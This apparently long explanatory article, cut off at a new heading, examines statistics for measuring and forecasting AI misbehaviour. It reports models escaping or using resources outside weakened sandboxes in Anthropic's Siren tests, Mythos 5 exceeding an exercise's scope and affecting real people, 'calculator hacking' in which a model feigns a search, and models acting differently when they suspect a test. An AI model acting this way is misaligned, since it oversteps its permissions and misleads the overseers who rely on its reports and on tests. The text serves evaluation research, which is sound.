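The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model as a judge to look for cheating in its evaluations. Its researchers adjusted the judge several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had identified. AISI describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the judge may still miss some cases. The rates are lower bounds only if hardly any false alarms remain. In the example above, the judge missed a tenth of the real cases, but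 false alarms still made the measured rate far too high.

### Two models at 3 per cent

Two models can have the same failure rate but pose different risks. For example, model A might always misbehave in three of 100 scenarios and never in the other 97, while model B misbehaves 3 per cent of the time in every scenario.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate per run | 3% | 3% |
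| Scenarios with at least one failure in ten runs | 3% | 26% |
| Failure rate in use if A's three scenarios make up 0.1% of use | 0.1% | 3% |
| Failure rate in use if A's three scenarios make up 30% of use | 30% | 3% |

The last two rows assume that real use consists only of situations like the 100 in the test. Model A's failure rate then depends on how often its three bad scenarios come up. Most users might never see a failure, while someone whose daily work matches one of those scenarios would see one every time. With model B, every user faces a 3 per cent chance of failure on each use, so the chance of seeing at least one failure grows with use. Model A is probably easier to fix, since its developer can identify and work on the three scenarios.

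Running each scenario once can't distinguish the models, but running each one ten times can. Model A's 30 failures would all fall in three scenarios, while model B's would be scattered over about 26. If the 100 scenarios are a random sample from a larger set, the extra runs also reduce the standard error of model B's failure rate from 1.7 percentage points to 0.5. Model A's standard error stays at 1.7 because rerunning a scenario that always fails adds no information, so only new scenarios would reduce it.

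The first two rows of the table also correspond to two ways of calculating an attack success rate. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that one response to request $x$ counts as a success for the attacker. Evaluators who take one response per request estimate the average of $p(x)$. Those who take ten, and count the request as a success if any response succeeds, estimate the average of $1-(1-p(x))^{10}$. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the meaning of "attack success rate" varies between and even within studies. A reader who compares one model's one-response rate with another's ten-response rate could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

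Taking more responses per request also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge flags 2 per cent of harmless responses at random and sees ten responses per request, it will record at least one "success" for about 18 per cent of requests, even if the model never produces anything harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a difference like the one between models A and B when they ran 100 harmful requests on a real model at different temperature settings. They estimated a separate success probability for each request. The average hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the individual probabilities became much more varied, which the average alone would not have shown.

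### Scenarios designed to produce misbehaviour

An attack success rate measures how often deliberate attempts to misuse a model succeed. Evaluators also measure *propensity*, which is how readily a model behaves in a certain way in given circumstances, as distinct from whether it can. When they study misbehaviour, they are mainly interested in cases where nobody asked the model to misbehave.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI built 11 test environments in which a model could misbehave (*Propensity Inference*, 2026). In one, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the AI. In another, a model reviews test transcripts from copies of itself and could recommend deployment despite signs of cheating. The first versions typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers modified them until some appeared.

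An absolute rate from a test like this depends partly on when the researchers stopped modifying the test. The first version would have given a rate of about zero, and further changes to the final version might have raised it. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in an ordinary office, where nobody has arranged the messages to bring out bad behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues study how the misbehaviour rate changes with the circumstances of the test. They randomly varied 12 features of the environments, collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models, and fitted a logistic regression. The same kind of model can score occupations, but here the labels record behaviour in the test, as classified by a language model. They express each effect as a change in odds. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 2, 5 per cent to nearly 10, and 33 per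 cent to 50.

Some of the largest effects came from explicit instructions, such as telling the model to pursue a goal, to act independently, or not to do anything humans would disapprove of. Companies write such instructions for their own AI systems, so two companies using the same model could see quite different rates. To predict its own rate from the estimated effects, a company would need to already know the rate under some other instructions, and the effects would have to be the same in its offices as in the test.

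Tuning can also distort conclusions about the causes of misbehaviour. Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a company plans to replace the model, and they adjust the scenario until the model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat of replacement and the rate falls, this does not show that the model was trying to preserve itself. The researchers had tuned the version with the threat, so many other changes might have lowered the rate too. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their modifications on randomly chosen combinations of features and models. They also avoid calling the behaviour "misaligned", because much of it was fairly benign and had other plausible explanations.

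PropensityBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests models under increasing pressure. The overall misbehaviour rate from such a test depends on which pressure levels it includes. For example, a model might misbehave in 2, 5, 15, 30 and 48 per cent of runs at five successive levels. The average is 20 per cent, but it falls to about 7 per cent without the top two levels. Neither average applies to a real workplace unless the pressure levels occur there in the same proportions.

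### Claude Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using software, often work in a *sandbox*, a closed-off space on a computer meant to keep them away from other files and networks. Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in sandboxes it had deliberately weakened. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

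*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether agents leave their sandboxes. Each agent gets a routine task in a flawed sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish the task. The test has 26 types of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The task descriptions include nudges, such as a sense of urgency, but never tell the agent to leave the sandbox or permit it to.

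Siren has three criteria for what counts as a failure, and they produce very different rates:

| Criterion | Recent Claude models |
|---|---|
| Reaching outside the sandbox, or trying to | 21–32% |
| Using something from outside | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2), 3.3% (Opus 5.5) |
| Using it without reasonable authorisation | 0.6–1.6% |

The 3.1 and 3.3 per cent figures appear to belong in the middle row, judging by Pogorelec's description and their size. A writer could therefore truthfully report either that recent Claude models misbehave in almost a third of scenarios or that they do so in about one in a hundred. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to matter, because it would amount to three or four cases in 1,700 scenarios, well within what chance could produce.

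The rates also depend on the test conditions. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards in its products. 杨 reports that when Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and its rules to the agent's instructions, attempts to reach outside it fell by 68 to 96 per cent, and to about 2 per cent of scenarios or fewer for the newest models. Adding a tool for reporting security flaws and an automatic check on the agent's actions reduced unauthorised use to zero in five models and 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells one underlying model under two names, with stricter safeguards in Fable. A rate measured on the bare model therefore doesn't show how often the products built on it misbehave.

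Some of these conditions disappeared in the press. O'Rahilly and Kaviani wrote that "in these deliberately tempting scenarios", recent models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Auton AI News, a small website, reported the results under the headline *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026). The headline leaves out the temptation and the weakened sandbox, gives only the top of the range, and describes reaching outside, which includes failed attempts, as "escapes". It does mention the lack of guardrails, and the article itself refers to attempts in "up to 32% of scenarios". But someone who saw only the headline could reasonably think that an unguarded agent has about a one-in-three chance of escaping.

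Other news reports were more careful. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), a SecurityWeek summary of the release, kept the words "in controlled tests". *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) also made clear that the models faced test scenarios, but stated that the newest ones misuse what they find outside less than 2 per cent of the time. If the 0.6 to 1.6 per cent is a share of all scenarios, as it seems to be, this statement uses the wrong denominator. The models reached outside, or tried to, in only 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, so they misused something in roughly 2 to 8 per cent of those.

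Anthropic warned that the results are not probabilities of risk in real use, according to 杨. Yet Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a WIRED article that says Siren will help researchers "evaluate the likelihood" of such behaviour. Siren can help, but researchers would also need to know how often real sandboxes have an opening with something useful beyond it. If one real session in 500 had such an opening, a model that reached outside 32 per cent of the time in the test would do so in about one real session in 1,600, assuming it behaved as it did in the test.

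Monitoring of actual use can produce much lower figures than evaluations do. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.1 reported a class of unwanted actions in less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, whereas the same model used outside resources without authorisation in 12.7 per cent of Siren scenarios. The second figure is more than a thousand times the first, but the two count different behaviours. They also use different units, since a completion is a single output from the model and a scenario can involve many.

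### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In one set of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider decline in how well people can oversee AI systems.

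Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests could appear harmless in them and act differently afterwards. Even without deception, an artificial-looking scenario might lower the measured rate of misbehaviour by prompting a model to be more careful. It could also raise the rate if a model breaks rules more freely because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

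Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, $m_1$ its misbehaviour rate when it does and $m_0$ its rate when it doesn't. If the situations are otherwise alike,

$$\text{test rate} - \text{rate in use} = (a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{use}})\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of test cases and 20 per cent of real ones, and misbehaves 3 per cent of the time when suspicious and 10 per cent when not. It would then misbehave in 3.3 per cent of test cases and 8.6 per cent of real ones. If it were just as suspicious in ordinary use as in tests, its suspicion would not bias the test rate. So one cannot tell from the 96 per cent alone whether the test rate is biased, or by how much.

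When a model is nearly always suspicious, a test also contains few cases that show how it behaves otherwise. If the 96 per cent figure, which comes from different tests, also applied to Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, only 4 per cent of cases would remain. An overall rate of 3.1 per cent would then be compatible with any rate from zero to 78 per cent in those cases. Even if evaluators could separate the two groups, the scenarios that look most like tests might also be the most likely to prompt misbehaviour, which would distort the comparison.

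A better method is to change the model's suspicion that it is being tested while keeping the scenario the same. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported such experiments in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). According to the talk's summary, removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Ordinary tests would therefore have made those models look better than they were. The size of the effect could easily differ for another model or type of misbehaviour. Apollo Research also points out that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to run some of these experiments.

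Researchers have no single agreed measure of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Counting what a model writes about being tested can therefore miss most cases. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked at internal activity. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. This criterion is stricter than considering the possibility of a test, so the 43 and 96 per cent figures don't contradict each other.

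The audit result suggests that awareness often affects the model's choices, but it doesn't show whether they become better or worse. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) criticises the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests, for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic also considers the new model's real-world behaviour harder to predict for this reason, though it rates the overall risk as low. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

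### The case for worst-case tests

Evaluators still have good reasons to use scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, because rare misbehaviour might never appear in ordinary tasks before release, leaving the developer with nothing to study or fix. One clear failure proves that a behaviour is possible, however artificial the scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues accept tuned scenarios for this purpose, although they object to using them carelessly to explain why a model misbehaves. O'Rahilly and Kaviani likewise use Siren to find concerning behaviour before release and to test remedies.

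Sometimes the behaviour in a test is itself a real incident, which shows without a probability model that such incidents can happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

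The 21 per cent rate is much less informative about the future. With only 43 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent, and that range applies only to the same exercise under the same conditions. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which it no longer does as standard, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off.

Worst-case tests are also useful for comparing models, because evaluators can keep the scenarios, criterion and conditions the same. The rate fell from 39 per cent for Mythos 5 to 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, a drop far too large to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the newer model behaves better in these scenarios, although neither figure measures the rate in ordinary use.

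It is less certain how far the improvement extends beyond the test. According to 杨, Anthropic has not fully established what caused the improvement, but its researchers think training models to respect boundaries may have helped. If the training scenarios closely resembled the test, the improvement might be smaller elsewhere. Newer models also seem more aware of being tested. Mythos 5.2 showed signs of this awareness in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, so part of the improvement could come from recognising the test more often. Anthropic could investigate this by running the old and new models on the same scenarios with their awareness of being tested suppressed.

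## Forecasting rare model behaviour from repeated sampling

A model that passes every test can still fail once people use it widely. If it answers 1,000 test queries without a failure, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, and people send language models billions of queries a day. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that plain sampling can't distinguish between very small rates. If the true rate is far below one in $n$, a sample of $n$ will almost always contain no failures, whether the rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. But differences between small rates can matter. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that models with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy still have estimated failure rates that differ by a factor of up to 2.4.

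In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to calculate the risk of failure in deployment from test data instead of assuming that the failure rate in testing would carry over. They measured how close each test query came to producing a failure, then forecast what would happen with many more queries of the same kind.

### Elicitation probabilities

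A model given the same harmful request 1,000 times may refuse 998 times and comply twice. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour, so for compliance here it is about 0.2 per cent. This is an ordinary frequency with a clear reference class, the model's answers to that exact query under fixed settings.

Jones and colleagues forecast three risks for a set of $n$ queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once if the model answers each query once. With $p_i$ for the elicitation probability of query $i$,

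$$\text{aggregate risk} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Suppose a model receives 100,000 queries, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer. The chance that none of them does is $0.99999^{100{,}000}$, or about 37 per cent, so the aggregate risk is about 63 per cent. A single bad query among 99,999 harmless ones could produce the same aggregate risk:

| | Every query at 0.00001 | One query at 0.63, the rest at 0 |
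|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 63% |
| Share of queries above 0.5 | None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

The developer could find and block the bad query in the right-hand case, but blocking any one query in the left-hand case would make almost no difference.

An aggregate risk means little without the number of queries it covers. If each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1 per cent over 1,000 queries and more than 99.99 per cent over a million. A developer who knows how many queries arrive each day can calculate the chance that the behaviour occurs on a given day.

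The aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one failure, is easy to confuse with the expected number of failures. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output will produce one on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance of none and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) confuses the two in a footnote, which gives the chance of at least one harmful output in this case as approximately 1, when it is 63 per cent.

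The formula also treats the elicitation probabilities as known. If they are equally likely to be all zero or all 2 in 100,000, the average is still 1 in 100,000, but the aggregate risk falls to 43 per cent. Errors shared by all the estimates don't average out as the number of queries grows.

### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

To forecast these risks, Jones and colleagues need the elicitation probabilities of queries that nobody has sent yet, especially the highest ones. They begin by converting each measured probability $p$ into a score,

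$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

using natural logarithms. This turns 0.00001 into −2.4, 0.01 into −1.5, 0.5 into 0.4 and 0.9 into 2.3. The scores have no upper limit, so a straight line through them can continue upwards without ever implying a probability above 1.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The *Gumbel-tail method* assumes that, among the highest scores,

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

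where $a$ is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood. For many distributions, the highest value in a large sample tends towards one of three patterns. In the pattern named after Gumbel, the tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason for expecting it here, an analogy with how language models improve during training, so the case for the method depends on how well its forecasts do.

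They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To find the score $Q$ that one query in $n$ will reach, they set $S$ to $1/n$:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p = e^{-e^{-Q}}$$

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives $a = -4.605$ and $b = -16.118$. The forecasts are then:

| Number of queries | Score $Q$ | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
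|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score. The ten highest test scores cover only the range between the top two rows, so the rows below those two are extrapolated. The same line gives the behaviour frequency. About one query in 54 million would exceed a score of 0.37, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw elicitation probabilities at random, taking the common ones from the test set and the rare ones from the line, and put them into the product formula.

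### How close the forecasts came

In their main experiments, another model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, designed to draw out dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models, all of which are now well behind the best models.

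The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72 per cent of the time. Their mean error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had a mean error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases and the baseline in 72 per cent. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

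A mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is surprisingly large if 72 per cent of forecasts were off by less than one. If both figures cover the same forecasts, as they appear to, the other 28 per cent were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these large errors probably involve tiny probabilities, such as mistaking one in a trillion for one in a quadrillion.

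The probabilities were so small partly because the researchers usually calculated the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence. They did this because sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken a lot of compute. A model could give the same information in many other words, so the calculated probability understates the chance of a dangerous answer.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to what a developer would want to know. The researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. A key term is only a rough sign that an answer contains useful instructions, and it doesn't show whether anyone could or would act on them.

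Another test used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with varying instructions that set up the model as an assistant. The forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts matter most when no test query has yet pushed the probability above 0.5. In those cases the gap was smaller, with errors of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

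None of these forecasts extended more than a thousandfold beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic chart. But a bend in the true tail that is too slight to notice over a thousandfold range could cause a large error over a millionfold range.

### When the test set lacks a rare kind of query

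The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This held in the experiments because the same model wrote both sets. In real use, the distribution shifts as attackers change their approach when it fails and people find new uses for better models. Scenarios designed to elicit bad behaviour would also break the assumption.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can fail even when both sets come from the same distribution. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to an unusual type that the model handles very badly. A test set of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, while 100,000 later queries will include about ten. If the test set includes none, the line describes the tail of the ordinary queries, and the forecast for the worst query can be far too low.

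Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates on real prompts. They took user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and calculated the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word is a trivial harm, but the result weakens the case for relying on the method with natural queries.

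They also found a bias in the opposite direction. The usual method for estimating the rarity of each of the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues, whose queries on each topic all came from one source, underestimated the risk in only about a third of cases.

They address this by training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and, with a gentler version of the training, by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They acknowledge that the training might lower a model's measured score without making it safer, for instance if the model moves a forbidden disclosure later in its reply.

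### Estimating the probability for a single query

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with a judge's verdict on the whole answer. To avoid sampling huge numbers of answers, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the alteration. With $o_1,\ldots,o_k$ for the altered model's answers and $h(o_i)$ equal to 1 if the judge calls an answer harmful and 0 if not,

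$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(o_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(o_i)}\,h(o_i)$$

If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100 tries and the original would give it once in a million, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually contain no failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates could also be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

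The researchers also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. Over 10,000 tries, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. The judge's false alarms also add up over so many tries, but when the same judge checked another model, Olmo-3-7B, it found harmful answers to only 18 per cent of the requests, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 74 per cent.

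Rewording a request changed its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it from about 1 in 8 million to 28 per cent. A low elicitation probability therefore applies only to the exact wording tested, and people who want the same thing will phrase it in many ways.

Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, with good results. They tested a random 30 per cent of 7,725 rewordings and checked the forecasts against the other 70 per cent. This was a much easier task than forecasting for real users, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and contained rewordings of the same requests.

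A probability can also be precise without describing real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often prompts generated from random numbers lead to extremely long or repetitive answers. Each stage of the method selects the most extreme tenth of the answers and generates new prompts similar to the ones that caused them. If 30 per cent of the prompts reach the target after three stages, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03 per cent. Testing models on the same distribution of prompts makes them easier to compare, but the paper states that its results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

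### Replaying real conversations

Developers can draw test queries from their records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

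This makes the forecast an event probability in nearly the full sense. The event is a reply that the grader flags, and the population is eligible ChatGPT traffic, which excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the period ran from 7 to 21 days after release. The same grader labels the replies used for both the forecast and the outcome, so agreement between the two doesn't test whether the labels are correct.

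Across 60 forecasts for three models, most of them made in retrospect, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that misbehaviour predicted to be more common generally was, but the correlation could be just as high if every forecast were ten times too high. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a more useful figure, a median error of a factor of 1.5. For an actual rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

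The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour about as well as assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where behaviour had changed, beating the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates shifted by a factor of at least 1.5. It also beat forecasts based on OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts in six of the nine categories where the researchers could compare them, but they don't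 treat this as a confirmed result because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests than traditional evaluations do. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.4 per cent for real ones, but it classified nearly all traditional evaluations that way. OpenAI has since extended the approach to coding agents. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, it found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another of its models.

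Replaying conversations can miss very rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers could in principle apply Jones and colleagues' extrapolation to replayed conversations, but the forecast would miss any dangerous kind of conversation absent from the sample.

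Researchers can also measure behaviour in real use instead of forecasting it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might be undermining users' judgement. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback, moderate or severe potential for such distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, so even a rate measured in real use can go out of date quickly.

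Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because a conversation rarely shows what the user did next. If one in 2,000 conversations had severe potential for harm, 100 million conversations would include 50,000 of them, but nobody could tell from that figure how many users had come to believe something false.

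## Expert estimates that turn benchmark scores into probabilities of harm

Records of a model's behaviour usually end with its answer, so someone has to estimate the steps between that answer and any damage. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, asks experts to do this for cyberattacks. The experts learn how well a model does on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and estimate how attacks would change if criminals could use that model.

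### From a test score to a sum of money

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide risk modeling into six steps. First, they choose a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, target and attack. Second, they split it into four parts: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Third, they estimate these parts for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, relying on past incidents where they can. Fourth, they choose the benchmark that seems most relevant to each part. Fifth, experts estimate each part if a model could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. Sixth, a computer simulation combines the estimates.

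The calculation at the centre of the method is a multiplication:

$$\text{expected annual damage} = N \times a \times p \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the attempts per attacker, $p$ the chance of success and $D$ the damage per success. In an invented case, 100 attackers make four attempts each, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim 1 million dollars. The expected damage is 20 million dollars a year. Experts then learn that a model can solve a certain difficult task, and they raise the chance of success to 8 per cent. If nothing else changes, the expected damage rises to 32 million.

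The experts chose 8 per cent for a model with this benchmark score, but the score itself is not used in the multiplication. Another panel could choose 6 or 12 per cent for the same score, which would make the expected damage 24 or 48 million dollars.

AI could also affect the other parts. With 150 attackers, five attempts each, an 8 per cent chance of success and 1.2 million dollars per success, the total would be 72 million dollars. That is 3.6 times the original figure, although no single part has grown by more than 60 per cent. Increases also compound within the chance of success, which the researchers usually split into stages that the attacker must all complete. With four stages, raising the chance of completing each one from 47 to 53 per cent raises the overall chance from about 5 to 8 per cent.

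Experts also state a range for each answer and how confident they are that the true value lies inside it. The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Keeping each expert's answers together can change the total. For example, one expert might expect 100 attackers and a 5 per cent success rate, while another expects 300 attackers and 15 per cent. With four attempts per attacker and 1 million dollars per success, their totals are 20 and 180 million dollars, which average 100 million. Averaging the attackers and success rates first would give only 80 million.

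The spread of totals from the simulation shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year. Suppose all the experts agree that a certain attack happens once a century on average and causes 2 billion dollars in damage. Every simulated total would then be 20 million dollars a year, but the actual loss would be zero in almost every year and 2 billion dollars in a year with an attack.

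Murray and colleagues explain that all the randomness in their simulation is of the first kind. But in their abstract they present the method as a way to state the probability that annual damage will exceed some amount. The simulation supports only the more careful version in their introduction, which is a level of confidence that *expected* annual damage will exceed that amount.

### Two groups, the same scores

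SaferAI tested the central step in a pilot study, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The study covered one stage of an attack by a criminal group. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of completing this stage without AI at 25 per cent. The experts in the pilot looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, which the fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of completing the stage if that puzzle was the hardest its AI model could solve.

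The average estimate was 30 to 35 per cent for the models of the time and 40 to 65 per cent for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The organisers had divided the experts into two groups, and much of the spread in the second range came from a disagreement between them. One group thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would help criminals a lot, because many of them lack technical skill. The other thought it would help only a little, because real attacks are not tidy, isolated problems like the puzzles.

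Both groups had the same information about the model but disagreed about what its scores imply, so more precise scores would not have settled the disagreement. The researchers drew a similar conclusion. They recommended tests that more closely resemble real attacks, or experiments that compare how much people achieve with and without AI, instead of more puzzles.

Only seven experts in the pilot answered every question, with about 15 minutes for each puzzle, and the researchers excluded answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. One participant's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75 to 30 per cent after the discussion. Participants also asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once. An event probability needs conditions like these to be specified. Otherwise, each expert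 has to assume their own, and the average combines answers to different questions.

### Nine risk models and one human panel

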